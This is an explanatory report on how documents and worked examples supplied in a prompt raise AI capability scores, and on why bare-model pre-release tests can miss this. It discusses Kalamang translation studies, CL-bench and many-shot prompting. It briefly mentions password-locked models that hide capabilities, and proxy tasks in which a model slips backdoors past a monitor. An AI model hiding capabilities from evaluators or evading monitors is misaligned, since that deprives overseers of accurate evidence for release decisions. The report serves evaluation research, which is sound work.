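# Skills learned from supplied documents, and what tests of AI models before release can miss

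## What does a capability test measure, and what can a prompt teach?

A pre-deployment capability assessment is a set of tests that a developer, or an outside body working with the developer, runs on an AI model before release. The tests look for abilities that would make serious harm easier, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone produce a biological weapon. Many developers publish policies that name a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they say they will add safeguards or restrict release. The tests provide evidence of whether a model has reached that threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on such tests, and that the results often fail to predict how a model behaves in the real world.

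For example, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced that the model had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), "with the right tools and access" the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI tightened its protections in response.

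The qualifier about tools and access matters because what a language model can do depends on what it is given, and text is about the easiest thing to give it. A user can paste a manual, a textbook chapter or a set of worked examples into the prompt, and the model may then manage a task that it failed without them. A bare-model test, in which the model gets the task instruction but no reference documents or worked examples, would record only the failure.

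### From a risk to a number

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, divides a capability evaluation into four steps. The evaluator first chooses a risk metric, such as the number of backdoors (hidden flaws that let an attacker in later) that a model would insert into a company's code each month. Nobody can observe that number before deployment, so the evaluator builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one or contains easier parts of it, such as programming problems in which the model tries to slip a backdoor past a monitor. The third step is elicitation, in which the evaluator tries to get the model's best performance on the proxy by using prompts, tools, examples or further training. Finally, the evaluator extrapolates from the proxy score to the risk metric.

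For misuse, the risk metric also needs a person in it. Carter Musheno, in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for a Washington policy institute, argues that an evaluation should specify the actor and the expertise, money, materials and tools that this actor already has. The same model then poses one level of risk in the hands of a novice and quite another in a well-equipped laboratory. (How much the model adds to those resources is its uplift, which takes a separate kind of study to measure.)

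A capability test estimates the upper limit of a model's performance, whereas a school exam or an ordinary benchmark estimates typical performance. Redwood Research defines a capability as an upper bound on the score that the model will achieve on the risk metric in a particular deployment. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) draws the same contrast and concludes that evaluators need large samples only to estimate an average. A handful of runs can be informative about an upper bound, even runs in which a person steps in to clear a CAPTCHA or restart a crashed server.

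Developers want an upper bound so they can argue, roughly, that since their best effort did not reach the threshold, nobody else's will, and they can release the model. If the estimate is too high, the developer adds safeguards it did not need and perhaps delays a product, which does real harm but can be undone. If the estimate is too low, the developer releases the model without the safeguards, and cannot recall the weights if it has published them. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, warn that a failure to elicit capabilities could lead to "catastrophic deployment decisions". Developers know this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one safety framework in which the developer promises to use prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use to "avoid underestimating model capabilities",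 but objects that the framework never links this effort to what real attackers would try.

Testing, however thorough, gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that it failed under those conditions. As Greenblatt and colleagues point out, it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because some prompt that nobody has found might bring it out. Evaluators therefore need a further argument to conclude that a model that failed in their tests will also fail for other people.

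Redwood Research argues that a test team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone-wolf terrorists who might try the same thing, and that each contractor is probably more skilled, so what defeats the team should defeat the terrorists. This comparison covers labour and skill, but it should also cover access to documents, since a hundred contractors without the relevant manual may well do worse than one attacker who has it.

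Probability makes the point sharper. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) stresses that a measured rate is not a property of the model alone. The rate also depends on four choices that the evaluator makes: how to elicit the behaviour, how to score it, which threat to assume and how to sample the runs. Change any of these and the number moves while the model stays exactly as it was. Let q1 be the chance that one run of the procedure draws the behaviour out of a model that has the capability, and q0 the chance that it does so with a model that lacks it. A failed run then shifts the odds that the model is capable by a factor of

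(1 − q1) / (1 − q0).

If a model passes a test with probability q1 = 0.9 when it has a capability and q0 = 0 when it lacks it, one failure cuts the odds that it has the capability to a tenth of what they were. But some capabilities appear only when the right document is in the prompt. When the model is tested without that document, q1 falls to the level of q0 and a failure multiplies the odds by 1. Failures then give no information about what the model could do with the document, however many times the test is run.

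*Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a capability claim that omits the elicitation conditions is only a claim about a test configuration. It cites an observation by the research organisation Apollo Research that models that fail with no examples, tools or supporting software often succeed with better elicitation.

### Weights and context

A language model gets what it needs for a task from two sources, one of which is its weights. These are the numbers, often many billions of them, that set how strongly the units of its neural network connect. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using a vast body of examples, and they then stay fixed in ordinary use. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights for a task or domain. It requires a dataset, computing power and either a copy of the weights or a provider willing to do the training.

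The other source is the context window, the text a model can take in at once. It holds the instructions, the user's question, any files and the conversation so far. Engineers count it in tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word. According to *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens in 2020, enough for a few pages. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 1,000,000 in February 2024, and Grok 4.20 had 2,000,000 in February 2026, which would hold a shelf of manuals. These are maximum sizes, and a model does not necessarily make good use of everything that fits. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, listed difficulty in using information from earlier in the context among the genuine limitations of models at the time.

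In-context learning is when a model does a task using information in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers first used the term for short lists of solved examples, but a grammar book or a repair manual can serve the same purpose. Supplying the document requires no engineering skill or special access. The model loses the ability once the document leaves the context, and inspecting the weights later would not show that the model ever had it.

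Redwood Research doubts that fine-tuning will always reveal everything a prompt could. Some future models might learn over weeks by updating an internal state, and training methods might fail to reproduce what they learn that way. This is speculation about designs not yet in general use, but it is a reason to test models with documents as well as with further training.

### Notation for the effect of a document

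Let M be a model, and hold everything else about the test constant: the tasks, the scoring rule, the tools, the harness (the software around the model that manages its files and context) and the number of attempts. Then:

- s(M, none) is the bare score, with no supplied document.
- s(M, D) is the score of the same model on the same tasks with document D in its input.
- s(M, D) − s(M, none) is the document gain of D.

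If a model solves 20 of 100 tasks without a handbook and 65 with it, the handbook's document gain is 45 percentage points. The gain can be negative, since a long and irrelevant text may distract the model. It depends on both the model and the document. A model that already knows the handbook's contents gains little from it, and two models that score equally without the handbook may score very differently with it. Models tested without documents may therefore rank differently than they would for an attacker who supplies good ones.

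For misuse, the quantity that counts is close to

the highest s(M, D) over every document D that the actor could obtain.

An actor's score may fall slightly short of the maximum over the documents available to them, because they may overlook the best document or fail to recognise it. Those documents differ between actors. A novice has a search engine, a trained chemist has journals and old lab notebooks, and a state programme has its own internal protocols. Using no document is always an option, so the maximum is never below the score without one, s(M, none). An evaluator can try only some of the documents, so the best score they find is also a lower bound on the maximum, but a higher and more useful one than s(M, none). Thresholds apply to the maximum score, not to the gain from a document. A document that lifts one model's score from 5 to 40 produces a larger gain than one that lifts another's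 from 85 to 95, but the second model may still be the one to worry about.

### Taught, reminded or copied

A document gain can arise in three different ways. Suppose a firm builds a bottling machine, the Tarn 40, and no text about it existed when the model's training ended. In the test, the model reads a description of a stoppage and must give the steps to restart the machine. The supplied document is the operator's manual.

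One question uses the error code BLX, which is not in the manual. But the manual explains that the first letter of a code identifies the station, the second the fault, and the third whether bottles remain inside. It also explains that operators must clear the stations from the outlet backwards. The model decodes the letters, applies the rule and gets the order right. The manual has taught it something, because the model could not have learned the code system in training.

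Another question concerns air in a hydraulic line. The model's training data contain many descriptions of how to bleed such a line, yet in the bare test the model only suggests calling a technician. The manual tells the operator to "bleed the line in the usual way" and gives no steps. Given that sentence, the model writes out the full procedure. The manual has *reminded* the model of a skill that was already in its weights.

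A third question is about the code KVR. The last page of the manual has a table with KVR in the left column and seven steps in the right, and the model answers by *copying* the seven steps.

Each question adds one point to the score, so the total doesn't show the difference between them. That difference appears when the task changes. With the code system, the model can handle codes that nobody has listed, and the bleeding procedure works on other machines, but the copied answer works only for KVR. A different hint might have prompted the bleeding procedure just as well.

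Experiments support at least part of this distinction. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) separated task recognition, in which examples show the model which familiar task it faces, from task learning, in which it learns a new mapping from the examples. They gave models three versions of solved classification problems, such as labeled film reviews. The first had correct labels. The second had random labels, which reveal the type of task but not which label fits which review. The third replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, such as numbers, that were reassigned for each prompt. Its wording gave no clue to the task, so only the pairing of reviews and symbols could help.

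Across 16 datasets and three families of models, accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as model size and the number of examples increased. It was still above chance, and even the smallest GPT-3 model, with eight examples, beat guessing by about 10 points. Accuracy with arbitrary symbols rose with both size and number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model matched the scores they got with correct labels. Small models could therefore use examples to recall a task they already knew, but learning what new labels meant took a large model. These are old models on simple tasks, and accuracy with symbols rose less steeply on the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. But if the trend holds, a bare-model test misses more as models grow.

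Two later papers add to the case for separate mechanisms. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that recognition and learning compete during a model's initial training. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that putting examples similar to the test question into the prompt did not affect whether the model recognised the task. A near-identical example is the closest that literature comes to supplying the answer in the prompt, so the result gives some support for treating copying separately from reminding.

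The line between teaching a model a skill and reminding it of one is less clear. Pan and colleagues concede that a model may map new patterns back onto concepts from its training, which would make task learning an advanced form of task recognition. Even with the Tarn 40, the model must already know what a code is and what it means to work backwards.

Evaluators disagree, at least implicitly, about which of these gains should count. Greenblatt and colleagues hold that a model has any capability it shows under some reasonable prompt, and that a prompt is not reasonable if it effectively provides the capability itself. An evaluator may therefore ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not paste in a French–English dictionary. The rule is sensible, because without it any system able to quote its input would have every skill that someone has written down. But they also say that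 the definition captures what a person could exploit through an API, the ordinary paid connection to a model. That seems wrong, because such a person can paste in the dictionary.

METR made a similar distinction in its 2024 guidelines. If a model fails because it lacks general facts, such as the current date or how its tools work, evaluators should supply them and discount the failure. If it fails because it lacks facts specific to one task, the failure is "real", and evaluators should try to overcome it on practice tasks but count it in the final test. This guards against hints that give away an answer. A manual fits neither category well, because it helps with every question about one machine but no others. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses. In a companion report, METR (2024) recommended adding a safety margin to the measured score for abilities that later improvements might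 unlock.

An attacker who gets a working answer doesn't care whether the model learned it, remembered it or copied it from the page. People trying to prevent misuse need to know the source, because it determines which defences can work. If a document reminded the model, the ability was already in the weights and other prompts may bring it out, so withholding that document protects nobody. If a document taught the model, searching the weights for the skill would have found nothing, and removing the subject from the training data may not help against a user who supplies the text. Copying can also help an attacker, even one who could have read the page without a model, because the model can find the right page among ten thousand and translate it. An AI agent with tools can then carry out the seven steps itself.

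## Can a model learn an unfamiliar skill from a document?

The Tarn 40 is an invented machine. To run the same experiment on a real model, researchers need a skill that the model cannot have learned in training. Such skills are rare because the training data includes much of the public internet. A language that hardly anyone writes is one of the few good candidates.

### A language with one grammar book

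Around 130 people speak Kalamang, most of them on the largest of the Karas Islands, off the coast of West Papua in Indonesia. Hardly any text in Kalamang exists, but the linguist Eline Visser has published a dictionary and a grammar of about 500 pages. In 2023 Visser, Garrett Tanzer and three colleagues turned this material into a test, described in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*. A model gets passages from the grammar, entries from the dictionary and some sentences with their translations, and then has to translate new sentences between English and Kalamang.

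A typical example in the grammar is *bal se sorat koraru*, "the dog has bitten the fish". Visser prints a gloss under it, a line that splits the words into parts and labels each part. The gloss shows that *sor* means "fish" and that the ending *-at* marks the fish as the object of the verb. Pages of prose between the examples explain how such endings work.

Tanzer and colleagues scored the translations with chrF, a measure of how many short runs of letters a translation shares with a reference translation. Let P be the share of the letter sequences in the model's output that also occur in the reference, and R the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the output. Then

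chrF = 100 × (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R),

usually with β = 2, which gives R more weight, and with sequences of one to six characters. The measure gives partial credit. A model that writes *sor* where the reference has *sorat* still matches three of the five letters and two of the four neighbouring pairs, although it has left out the very ending that the grammar explains.

*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original study scored 45.8 translating from English into Kalamang, using workarounds because the whole grammar book did not fit into the context window. A linguist who did the same task from the same materials scored 57.0. For its 2024 Gemini 1.5 report, Google put the entire book into a context window of 1 million tokens, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 59.1, higher than the linguist.

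Those models are now several generations old, and the comparison was less reliable than it sounded. Each test set held only 50 short, easy sentences. The person may have learned from the test sentences while working through them, and in Google's study the same person, who was not fluent, rated both the model's translations and their own. Later researchers disagree about whether the model beat the person. Shaw and colleagues call the Gemini score better than human, while Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, write that the models in both studies fell short of the human baseline. When Shaw and colleagues reran the test with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the standard deviation was about three points, so a two-point lead is weak evidence of a real difference.

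The evidence does support a gain over an empty prompt. GPT-4.1 scored 17.4 with no materials and 58.2 with the grammar and sample sentences, a document gain of about 41 points on a language that could barely have appeared in its training data.

### Examples against explanations

A grammar book contains both explanations and example sentences, and it matters to a tester which of them the model learns from. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* by splitting Visser's grammar into two files. One held the example sentences, with their glosses and some word pairs, and ran to about 18,000 words. The other held the explanations and ran to about 81,000. They then gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model in the same family as Pro, either file alone or the whole book.

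They also merged the two test sets into one of 100 sentences and scored it with chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words, which makes it more sensitive to word order. Its scores are not comparable to the chrF scores above. The last column of the table shows how many of the distinct Kalamang words in the reference translations appear in the prompt.

| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English | Kalamang test words covered |
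|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 | 0% |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 | 35.0% |
| Example sentences without glosses | 26.6 | 33.1 | 46.3% |
| Word list | 29.1 | 27.9 | 54.3% |
| Examples as the book prints them | 30.8 | 34.7 | 41.4% |
| Glossed examples, tidied and labelled | 33.7 | 32.8 | 39.3% |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 | 45.7% |
| Five similar examples per word | 38.9 | 33.4 | 46.3% |

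Aycock and colleagues emphasize the 0.7-point difference between the model's scores with the whole book (34.4) and with the tidied examples (33.7). When translating into English, the model scored 0.3 points lower with the book than with the examples as printed. They conclude that almost all of the model's translation ability came from the examples, and they found no evidence that it used the explanations effectively.

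Much in the table supports their view that the model used the 81,000 words of linguistics as a dictionary. The explanations alone raised the score from 11.0 to 22.6, but they contain Kalamang words throughout, and a plain word list with no grammar scored 29.1. Even a program that replaces each word with its dictionary entry scored 18.9. Across 17 prompts, the share of test words covered accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in scores for translation into Kalamang.

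Explanations may still help, because the 0.7-point difference depends on what the book is compared with. Deleting the prose and leaving the examples as Visser printed them lowers the score by 3.6 points. Aycock and colleagues attribute that larger gap to extra vocabulary in the prose. They may be right, but vocabulary doesn't explain everything. The unglossed examples and the "five similar examples" prompts cover exactly the same share of test words, yet they scored about 12 points apart, at 26.6 and 38.9.

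The results with glosses are also hard to reconcile with the conclusion. Adding glosses to the bare example sentences raised the score for translation into Kalamang by seven points, even though the share of whole words covered went down. A gloss that reads "fish, object" is a short grammatical explanation as well as a word-by-word translation, so some of the seven points probably come from grammar, though not necessarily all. The measure also gives partial credit for *sor* without *-at*, so a model's score will rise only a little when it learns to use *-at*.

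So the finding is only that one small model from 2024, tested on 100 sentences, gained little measurable benefit from long prose once it had short labelled examples. Aycock and colleagues also found that grammar did help the model with two tasks, telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones and writing glosses. On both tasks, the best prompt combined the book's examples with a plain list of grammatical features, such as whether the language has articles. The gains over examples alone were small, up to three percentage points on scrambled sentences and 0.7 on glosses. At glossing, the model scored 40.1 per cent with the full book and 45.4 per cent with only the book's examples.

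More text can also do harm. Gemini already knew some Guarani, a language of Paraguay, and scored 26.6 into it with no materials. With a Guarani grammar in the prompt it scored 22.2, a negative document gain. An evaluator who tried that one book and stopped would conclude that documents make no difference or make things worse. With a handful of well-chosen examples instead, the score rose to 29.2. (What happens when the examples run into the hundreds is a question for the next section.)

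Aycock and colleagues also fine-tuned a small translation model on the book's example sentences, which took an hour on one graphics processor. The model scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, level with Gemini prompted with the whole book. Supplying a document is therefore not always the strongest way to bring out a skill.

### More languages and newer models

Hus and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Back to School*, repeated the exercise with GPT-4-turbo on 16 languages, at a cost of about $15,000. They started from a prompt with dictionary entries and sample sentences and then added a grammar book. The book lowered the score for translating English into Kalamang from 41.9 to 37.3, but raised the score for the reverse direction from 27.6 to 34.8. Across all the languages, the average score fell from 30.3 to 26.7 for translating into the rare language and rose from 35.7 to 37.5 for translating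 out of it.

The largest effect was on Natugu, where adding the grammar raised the score for translation into English from 9.9 to 23.7. Because these books also contain example sentences, the experiment can't show that their explanations caused the improvement. For six languages, the best prompt for translating into English contained no reference material. These tended to be the languages with the most text online, which GPT-4 had probably seen in training. Hus and Anastasopoulos suggest that grammars are most useful where fewer than 1,000 translated sentences exist.

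Shaw and colleagues wanted to know how much of the Kalamang result came from easy sentences. In their rerun, GPT-4.1 scored 44.7 with the grammar alone, 56.7 with sample sentences alone, and 58.2 with both. The rise from 17.4 to 44.7 may overstate how much the explanations helped, because "grammar" in their other experiments meant the full book with its embedded examples, and it may mean the same here.

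The researchers then tested Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers around Lake Chad but very little presence online. The materials were a dictionary and a 373-page grammar that nobody had digitised before, and native speakers translated two sets of 1,000 realistic sentences. Scores fell sharply. On sentences built around dictionary words, GPT-4.1 scored 13.6 with no materials, 17.7 with the full grammar, and 19.2 with only the sentences taken from the grammar. On sentences about health and humanitarian aid, the corresponding scores were 16.0, 23.4 and 24.3.

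Kanuri speakers translated the results back into English to check meaning as well as spelling. The advice to keep away from someone shouting in public came back as "Whoever constantly investigates where meetings are being held should always be informed."

A human linguist with no real knowledge of Kanuri used the same grammar and dictionary to translate 102 of the dictionary-based sentences and scored 19.3, almost exactly what the model got from the sample sentences. One person is a weak baseline, but the match suggests that the materials partly limited the scores. A 373-page grammar may not contain enough for any reader to translate an ordinary sentence about sanitation. This is reassuring for someone assessing misuse, because a document on a hard subject can be long and accurate but still insufficient.

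Unlike these studies, Petty and colleagues gave a model only rules, using languages they had invented. They generated pairs of artificial languages from a formal grammar, a list of rules in which every rule has one half for each language. For example, in a grammar for English and Japanese, one rule would pair "verb, then object" with "object, then verb", and other rules would pair the words. Together they would turn "I open the box" into *watashi wa hako wo akemasu*. The prompt contained the rule list and one sentence to translate, with no sample translations. Because the vocabulary was newly generated, the model could not have seen any of it in training. An answer counted only if it matched the correct translation exactly.

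GPT-5 translated almost perfectly with the smallest grammars and the shortest sentences. It handled word order well, even when the target language put the object first and the subject last, which fewer than one per cent of human languages do. Accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew from hundreds of words to the thousands that a human language needs, and it fell again for sentences of more than 20 words. Verb endings and less common scripts also reduced accuracy. When GPT-5 and the other models made mistakes, they usually chose the wrong word from the target vocabulary, made one up, or left a word untranslated.

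Petty and colleagues present this as evidence against Aycock and colleagues, and they are right on the main point, that a model can act on a description without any worked examples. But a formal rule is much tidier than a paragraph of a reference grammar, and the rule list also serves as a complete dictionary. The experiment therefore leaves open how much models use the kind of prose that people actually write.

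### CL-bench: 500 documents that no model has seen

Misuse would draw on many skills besides translation, such as following a protocol, operating unfamiliar software and working out what a set of measurements implies. The broadest test so far of learning from a document is CL-bench, which Dou, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent and Fudan University released in February 2026. It has 1,899 tasks that depend on 500 supplied documents, which they call contexts. A context is about 10,000 tokens long on average and 65,000 at most.

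Domain experts wrote the material and tried to ensure that the models had not seen it in training. Some of it is invented, such as the complete legal system of a fictional country. Some is real material with the facts or definitions changed, so that a model relying on what it learned in training will give wrong answers. The rest comes from obscure or very recent sources. Each context and its tasks took an expert about 20 hours to prepare.

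The tasks fall into four groups. In the first, the model applies specialist knowledge, for example by deciding a case under the invented laws. In the second, it works within a system of rules, such as a new game or programming language. In the third, it carries out procedures, often from product manuals. In the fourth, it works out the rules itself from data or a simulated environment that the document provides.

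Each task comes with a checklist of yes-or-no requirements, 16.6 on average, and counts as solved only if the answer meets every one. GPT-5.1 marks the answers. Dou and colleagues had people check 100 of its judgments and found more than 90 per cent correct. Two other models they tried as markers agreed with GPT-5.1 more than 90 per cent of the time.

In one task, the document is the programming manual for a fleet of delivery drones run by a fictional company, SkyNet Logistics. It lists commands for navigation, payload and safety, and one safety command, a request for airspace clearance, is compulsory. The model must turn an operator's instructions into code using only commands in the manual, and it must refuse anything unsafe and offer a compliant alternative.

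In one test task, an operator urgently wants drone D-998 to carry hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and tells the model to skip the safety checks with a command named force_launch_override. The command does not exist, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro detected this and refused to use it. Its alternative left out the airspace request, even though its explanation mentioned a related error code, and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. The response met two of the four requirements and scored zero.

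Ten leading models of the time solved 17.2 per cent of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7 per cent, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1 per cent. The average fell to 11.8 per cent on tasks where the models had to infer the rules from data or work inside a simulation. The models did best on documents that resemble a reference manual. On legal and regulatory rules, every model solved more than 29 per cent of the tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40 per cent.

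All the models did worse with longer documents. Most solved 25 to 35 per cent of tasks when the document was under 4,000 tokens and 5 to 10 per cent when it was over 32,000. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 18.1 per cent, well below its predecessor.

### Weak with the document, nearly blank without it

Dou and colleagues read their results as a failure, and in absolute terms it is hard to disagree. A model that solves fewer than a quarter of its tasks with all the necessary information in front of it is not a fast learner. (How a person would do is unknown, because they did not test any. The experts who wrote the documents could hardly serve as subjects.)

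A safety evaluator should look at a different number. To check that the tasks really depended on the documents, Dou and colleagues drew 1,000 of them at random and gave them to GPT-5.1 with the documents removed. It solved 0.9 per cent. In the notation of the previous section,

s(M, none) ≈ 0.9 and s(M, D) ≈ 23.7,

which makes the document gain about 23 percentage points. The two scores come from slightly different sets of tasks, so the subtraction is approximate. It is still a large gap. Per 1,000 tasks, a bare-model test would have recorded about nine successes where the same model with the documents achieves about 237. More than 95 per cent of what the model could do would have been missing from the result.

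A model can fail without the document because it lacks the skill or because it lacks the specific facts. Another CL-bench task asks for the angle at which an electron entered a magnetic field, given a table of its positions as it spirals through. Nobody could answer without the table, but the physics needed to use it was almost certainly in the model's training. The drone commands and the invented laws are better examples of teaching, since there the document supplies the rules. CL-bench doesn't separate the two causes of failure, so its 23 points are an upper estimate of how much the model learned and a fair estimate of how much a test without documents misses.

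The check also used only one model and one sample. Dou and colleagues built the benchmark so that the documents would be indispensable, so the 0.9 per cent result confirms that the design worked. It cannot be used as an estimate for biology or computer security, where models have read a great deal in training and score much higher on tests without documents. The gap between scores with and without documents could be far smaller in those fields, and measuring it would require the same comparison on tasks from them.

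### How the models fail

Most of the failures in CL-bench were partial, so the low scores offer little reassurance. On the electron task, GPT-5.2 computed the correct angle, which would have been enough for someone who wanted only that. It still scored zero because it had not justified its assumption about the direction of the field or stated the units of the positions.

Dou and colleagues sorted the failed answers by type of error, and one answer could show several. Depending on the model, 55 to 66 per cent of failures involved overlooking something in the document, and 60 to 66 per cent involved misapplying something in it. About a third to nearly a half involved breaking formatting instructions. The better models overlooked less than the weaker ones but misapplied the material about as often. Extra reasoning made little difference for GPT-5.1, whose score rose from 21.2 per cent at its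 lowest reasoning setting to 23.7 per cent at its highest.

In July 2026 Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, looked at the checklists item by item. In their run GPT-5.1 solved 22.55 per cent of the tasks but met 76 per cent of the individual requirements. The all-or-nothing rule accounts for the difference. If a model met every requirement independently with a probability of 0.76, it would complete a list of 16.6 of them about one time in a hundred:

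0.76^16.6 ≈ 0.01.

The actual rate is about twenty times higher, so the misses must cluster in certain answers while others have none. In 281 tasks, the model fell one item short of full marks.

Zhong and colleagues distinguish requirements that test content, which is what the answer states, from those that test a local specification, which is a rule in the document about how a valid answer must look or proceed. In their example, the model must spot a missing entry in a log of events, which is content, and flag it with the exact words that the manual prescribes, which is a specification. When an answer missed only one requirement, that requirement was a specification three-quarters of the time. Most specifications cannot be guessed from the user's question, but nearly all of them (95.5 per cent) can be traced to the document.

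Some of these failures are quibbles about format that no attacker would care about. But only about one in seven of the benchmark's specifications concerns layout, exact wording or tone. Most are checks to carry out, special cases, forbidden actions and the order of steps. The airspace request was one missing line, and in a chemical procedure or an attack on a well-defended network, one missing line can ruin the whole attempt. Strict scoring therefore understates the danger when the missed item is cosmetic, and gets it about right when the item is a step that has to work. Someone has to read the failures to tell which kind of item was missed.

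The same study shows how much scores depend on elicitation even after the document is in the prompt. Zhong and colleagues first tried twelve existing methods for searching the document, reorganising it or checking the answer. None beat a plain prompt by more than one percentage point. They then had the model list the document's specifications before answering, write a draft, check the draft against the list and repair it. With the same weights and documents, GPT-5.1's score rose from 22.55 to 28.14 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1 to 22.3, and that of the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B from 14.1 to 19.4. A tester who pastes in a manual and asks the question once can therefore underestimate what the model can do with it.

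All of these scores come from models released before GPT-6 Astra. There is reason to expect newer models to do better, because developers can train for this skill directly. In *Context-CoT*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) generated 705 artificial documents with 4,179 questions and had stronger models reason through them by first picking out the relevant rules and then applying them. They kept the lines of reasoning that passed a checklist and that a small model could most easily imitate, then fine-tuned small open models on them. They report significant gains on CL-bench, although the training set contained none of its material.

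If that result holds up for larger models, a developer could make a model better at following a dangerous protocol without adding any dangerous knowledge to it. The training texts can be harmless, such as dishwasher manuals and the laws of imaginary countries, because the training improves the model's ability to use whatever document it is given next. A test of what the model knows on its own would give the same score before and after the training, so it would not detect the improvement.

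## What do hundreds of worked examples add?

A user can describe a task to a model, or show it examples of the task already done and let it work out what to do. Many-shot prompting takes the second approach, with a prompt that contains dozens to thousands of worked examples followed by the case the user wants solved.

### What goes in the prompt, and what it costs

The simplest worked example is an input and its correct output, such as a bank customer's message and the category it belongs in. Examples of problems with several steps usually include the reasoning too, which makes them much longer. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that one solved geometry problem could take up as much room as 30 bank messages, so they used no more than 128 examples.

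Hundreds of worked examples may also be hard to find. A single manual may cover a procedure, but hundreds of solved cases exist only where people have done the task hundreds of times, and they may not have done a rare and dangerous task that often. The reasoning behind each answer is easier to get. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 three human-written explanations for each task, and the model wrote the rest from the questions and their answers.

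The user pays for the long prompt every time the model answers. Honda and colleagues ran 100 logic questions through GPT-4.1. With 8 examples in the prompt, the input cost $0.06 and the run took 158 seconds. With 150 examples, the input cost $1.20 and the run took 288 seconds, even though the provider stored the processed examples and charged a reduced rate for reusing them.

Fine-tuning on the same examples costs more upfront than putting them in the prompt, but less per question because the prompts stay short. Many providers of leading models restrict fine-tuning or don't offer it, though, so someone misusing a closed model may have only the prompt to work with.

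### From 10 examples to 1,000

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, measured how accuracy changes with the number of examples, mostly in open models of about 7 billion parameters. In five of their tasks, the models sorted short texts into categories, ranging from 6 types of question to 151 kinds of request. For a version of Llama 2 with an 80,000-token context window, going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised accuracy by 36.8 points on average and by 50.8 points at most.

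Some of that rise comes just from covering more categories. The bank messages fall into 77 categories, so a prompt with ten examples leaves at least 67 of them without an example.

Bertsch and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 on the same data in two ways. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, while LoRA, which needs less compute, trains a small addition to them. With few examples, prompting generally beat LoRA, and on most tasks LoRA did not catch up even with more data. Full fine-tuning gave the best results on most tasks, but only with far more examples than the prompt could hold. On the task with 151 categories, neither method beat prompting with the same number of examples.

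*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in mathematics. Three examples in the prompt did as well as fine-tuning on 5,000, but with more data, fine-tuning kept improving while prompting got worse. An evaluator who tries only one method can therefore miss abilities that the other would have revealed.

### Learning a rule or looking up a case

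As a language model processes a prompt, each token can draw on all the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. Bertsch and colleagues cut most of these links between examples by dividing the examples into blocks and letting each one draw only on its own block, the two blocks before it and the first block in the prompt. The final question could still draw on everything. With blocks of 50 examples, the model kept 95 per cent of its usual accuracy on the bank messages, and blocks of similar size were enough on the other tasks. With fewer than ten examples per block, accuracy fell almost to zero.

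Bertsch and colleagues conclude that the model mostly looks up similar cases when the question arrives and reuses their labels. If it had been building a rule by comparing examples far apart in the prompt, the cuts should have clearly hurt its performance. Another of their results also fits the lookup explanation. Choosing examples that shared words with the question beat choosing at random by 51.5 points when the prompt held one example, but by only 4.9 points when it held 1,500, probably because a large random set contains a close match anyway.

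Looking up a label is closer to copying than to learning a skill, and it should fail on a case that resembles none of the examples. But the experiment doesn't rule out learning, because the model still had access to every example when it processed the final question and could have combined them then. Sorting messages is also a task that suits look-up.

Chung and colleagues tested problems that need several steps. For each test question, they picked either the most similar or the least similar solved questions as examples, and averaged the results over five models. Similar examples did better on the bank messages. On geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories, they did worse than dissimilar or unselected ones, so any benefit from examples on these tasks doesn't come from copying the label of the closest match. Two geometry problems can share most of their wording but need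 different methods, in which case a model that borrows the method of the nearest example will go wrong.

Only the models trained to reason at length before answering gained from more solved problems. On geometry, the open model Qwen3-14B's score rose from 66.2 per cent with 16 examples to 73.1 per cent with 128, and its reasoning got about a quarter shorter. Given the same 128 examples with reasoning switched off, it scored 65.8 per cent. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which had no such training, sometimes got worse as examples were added.

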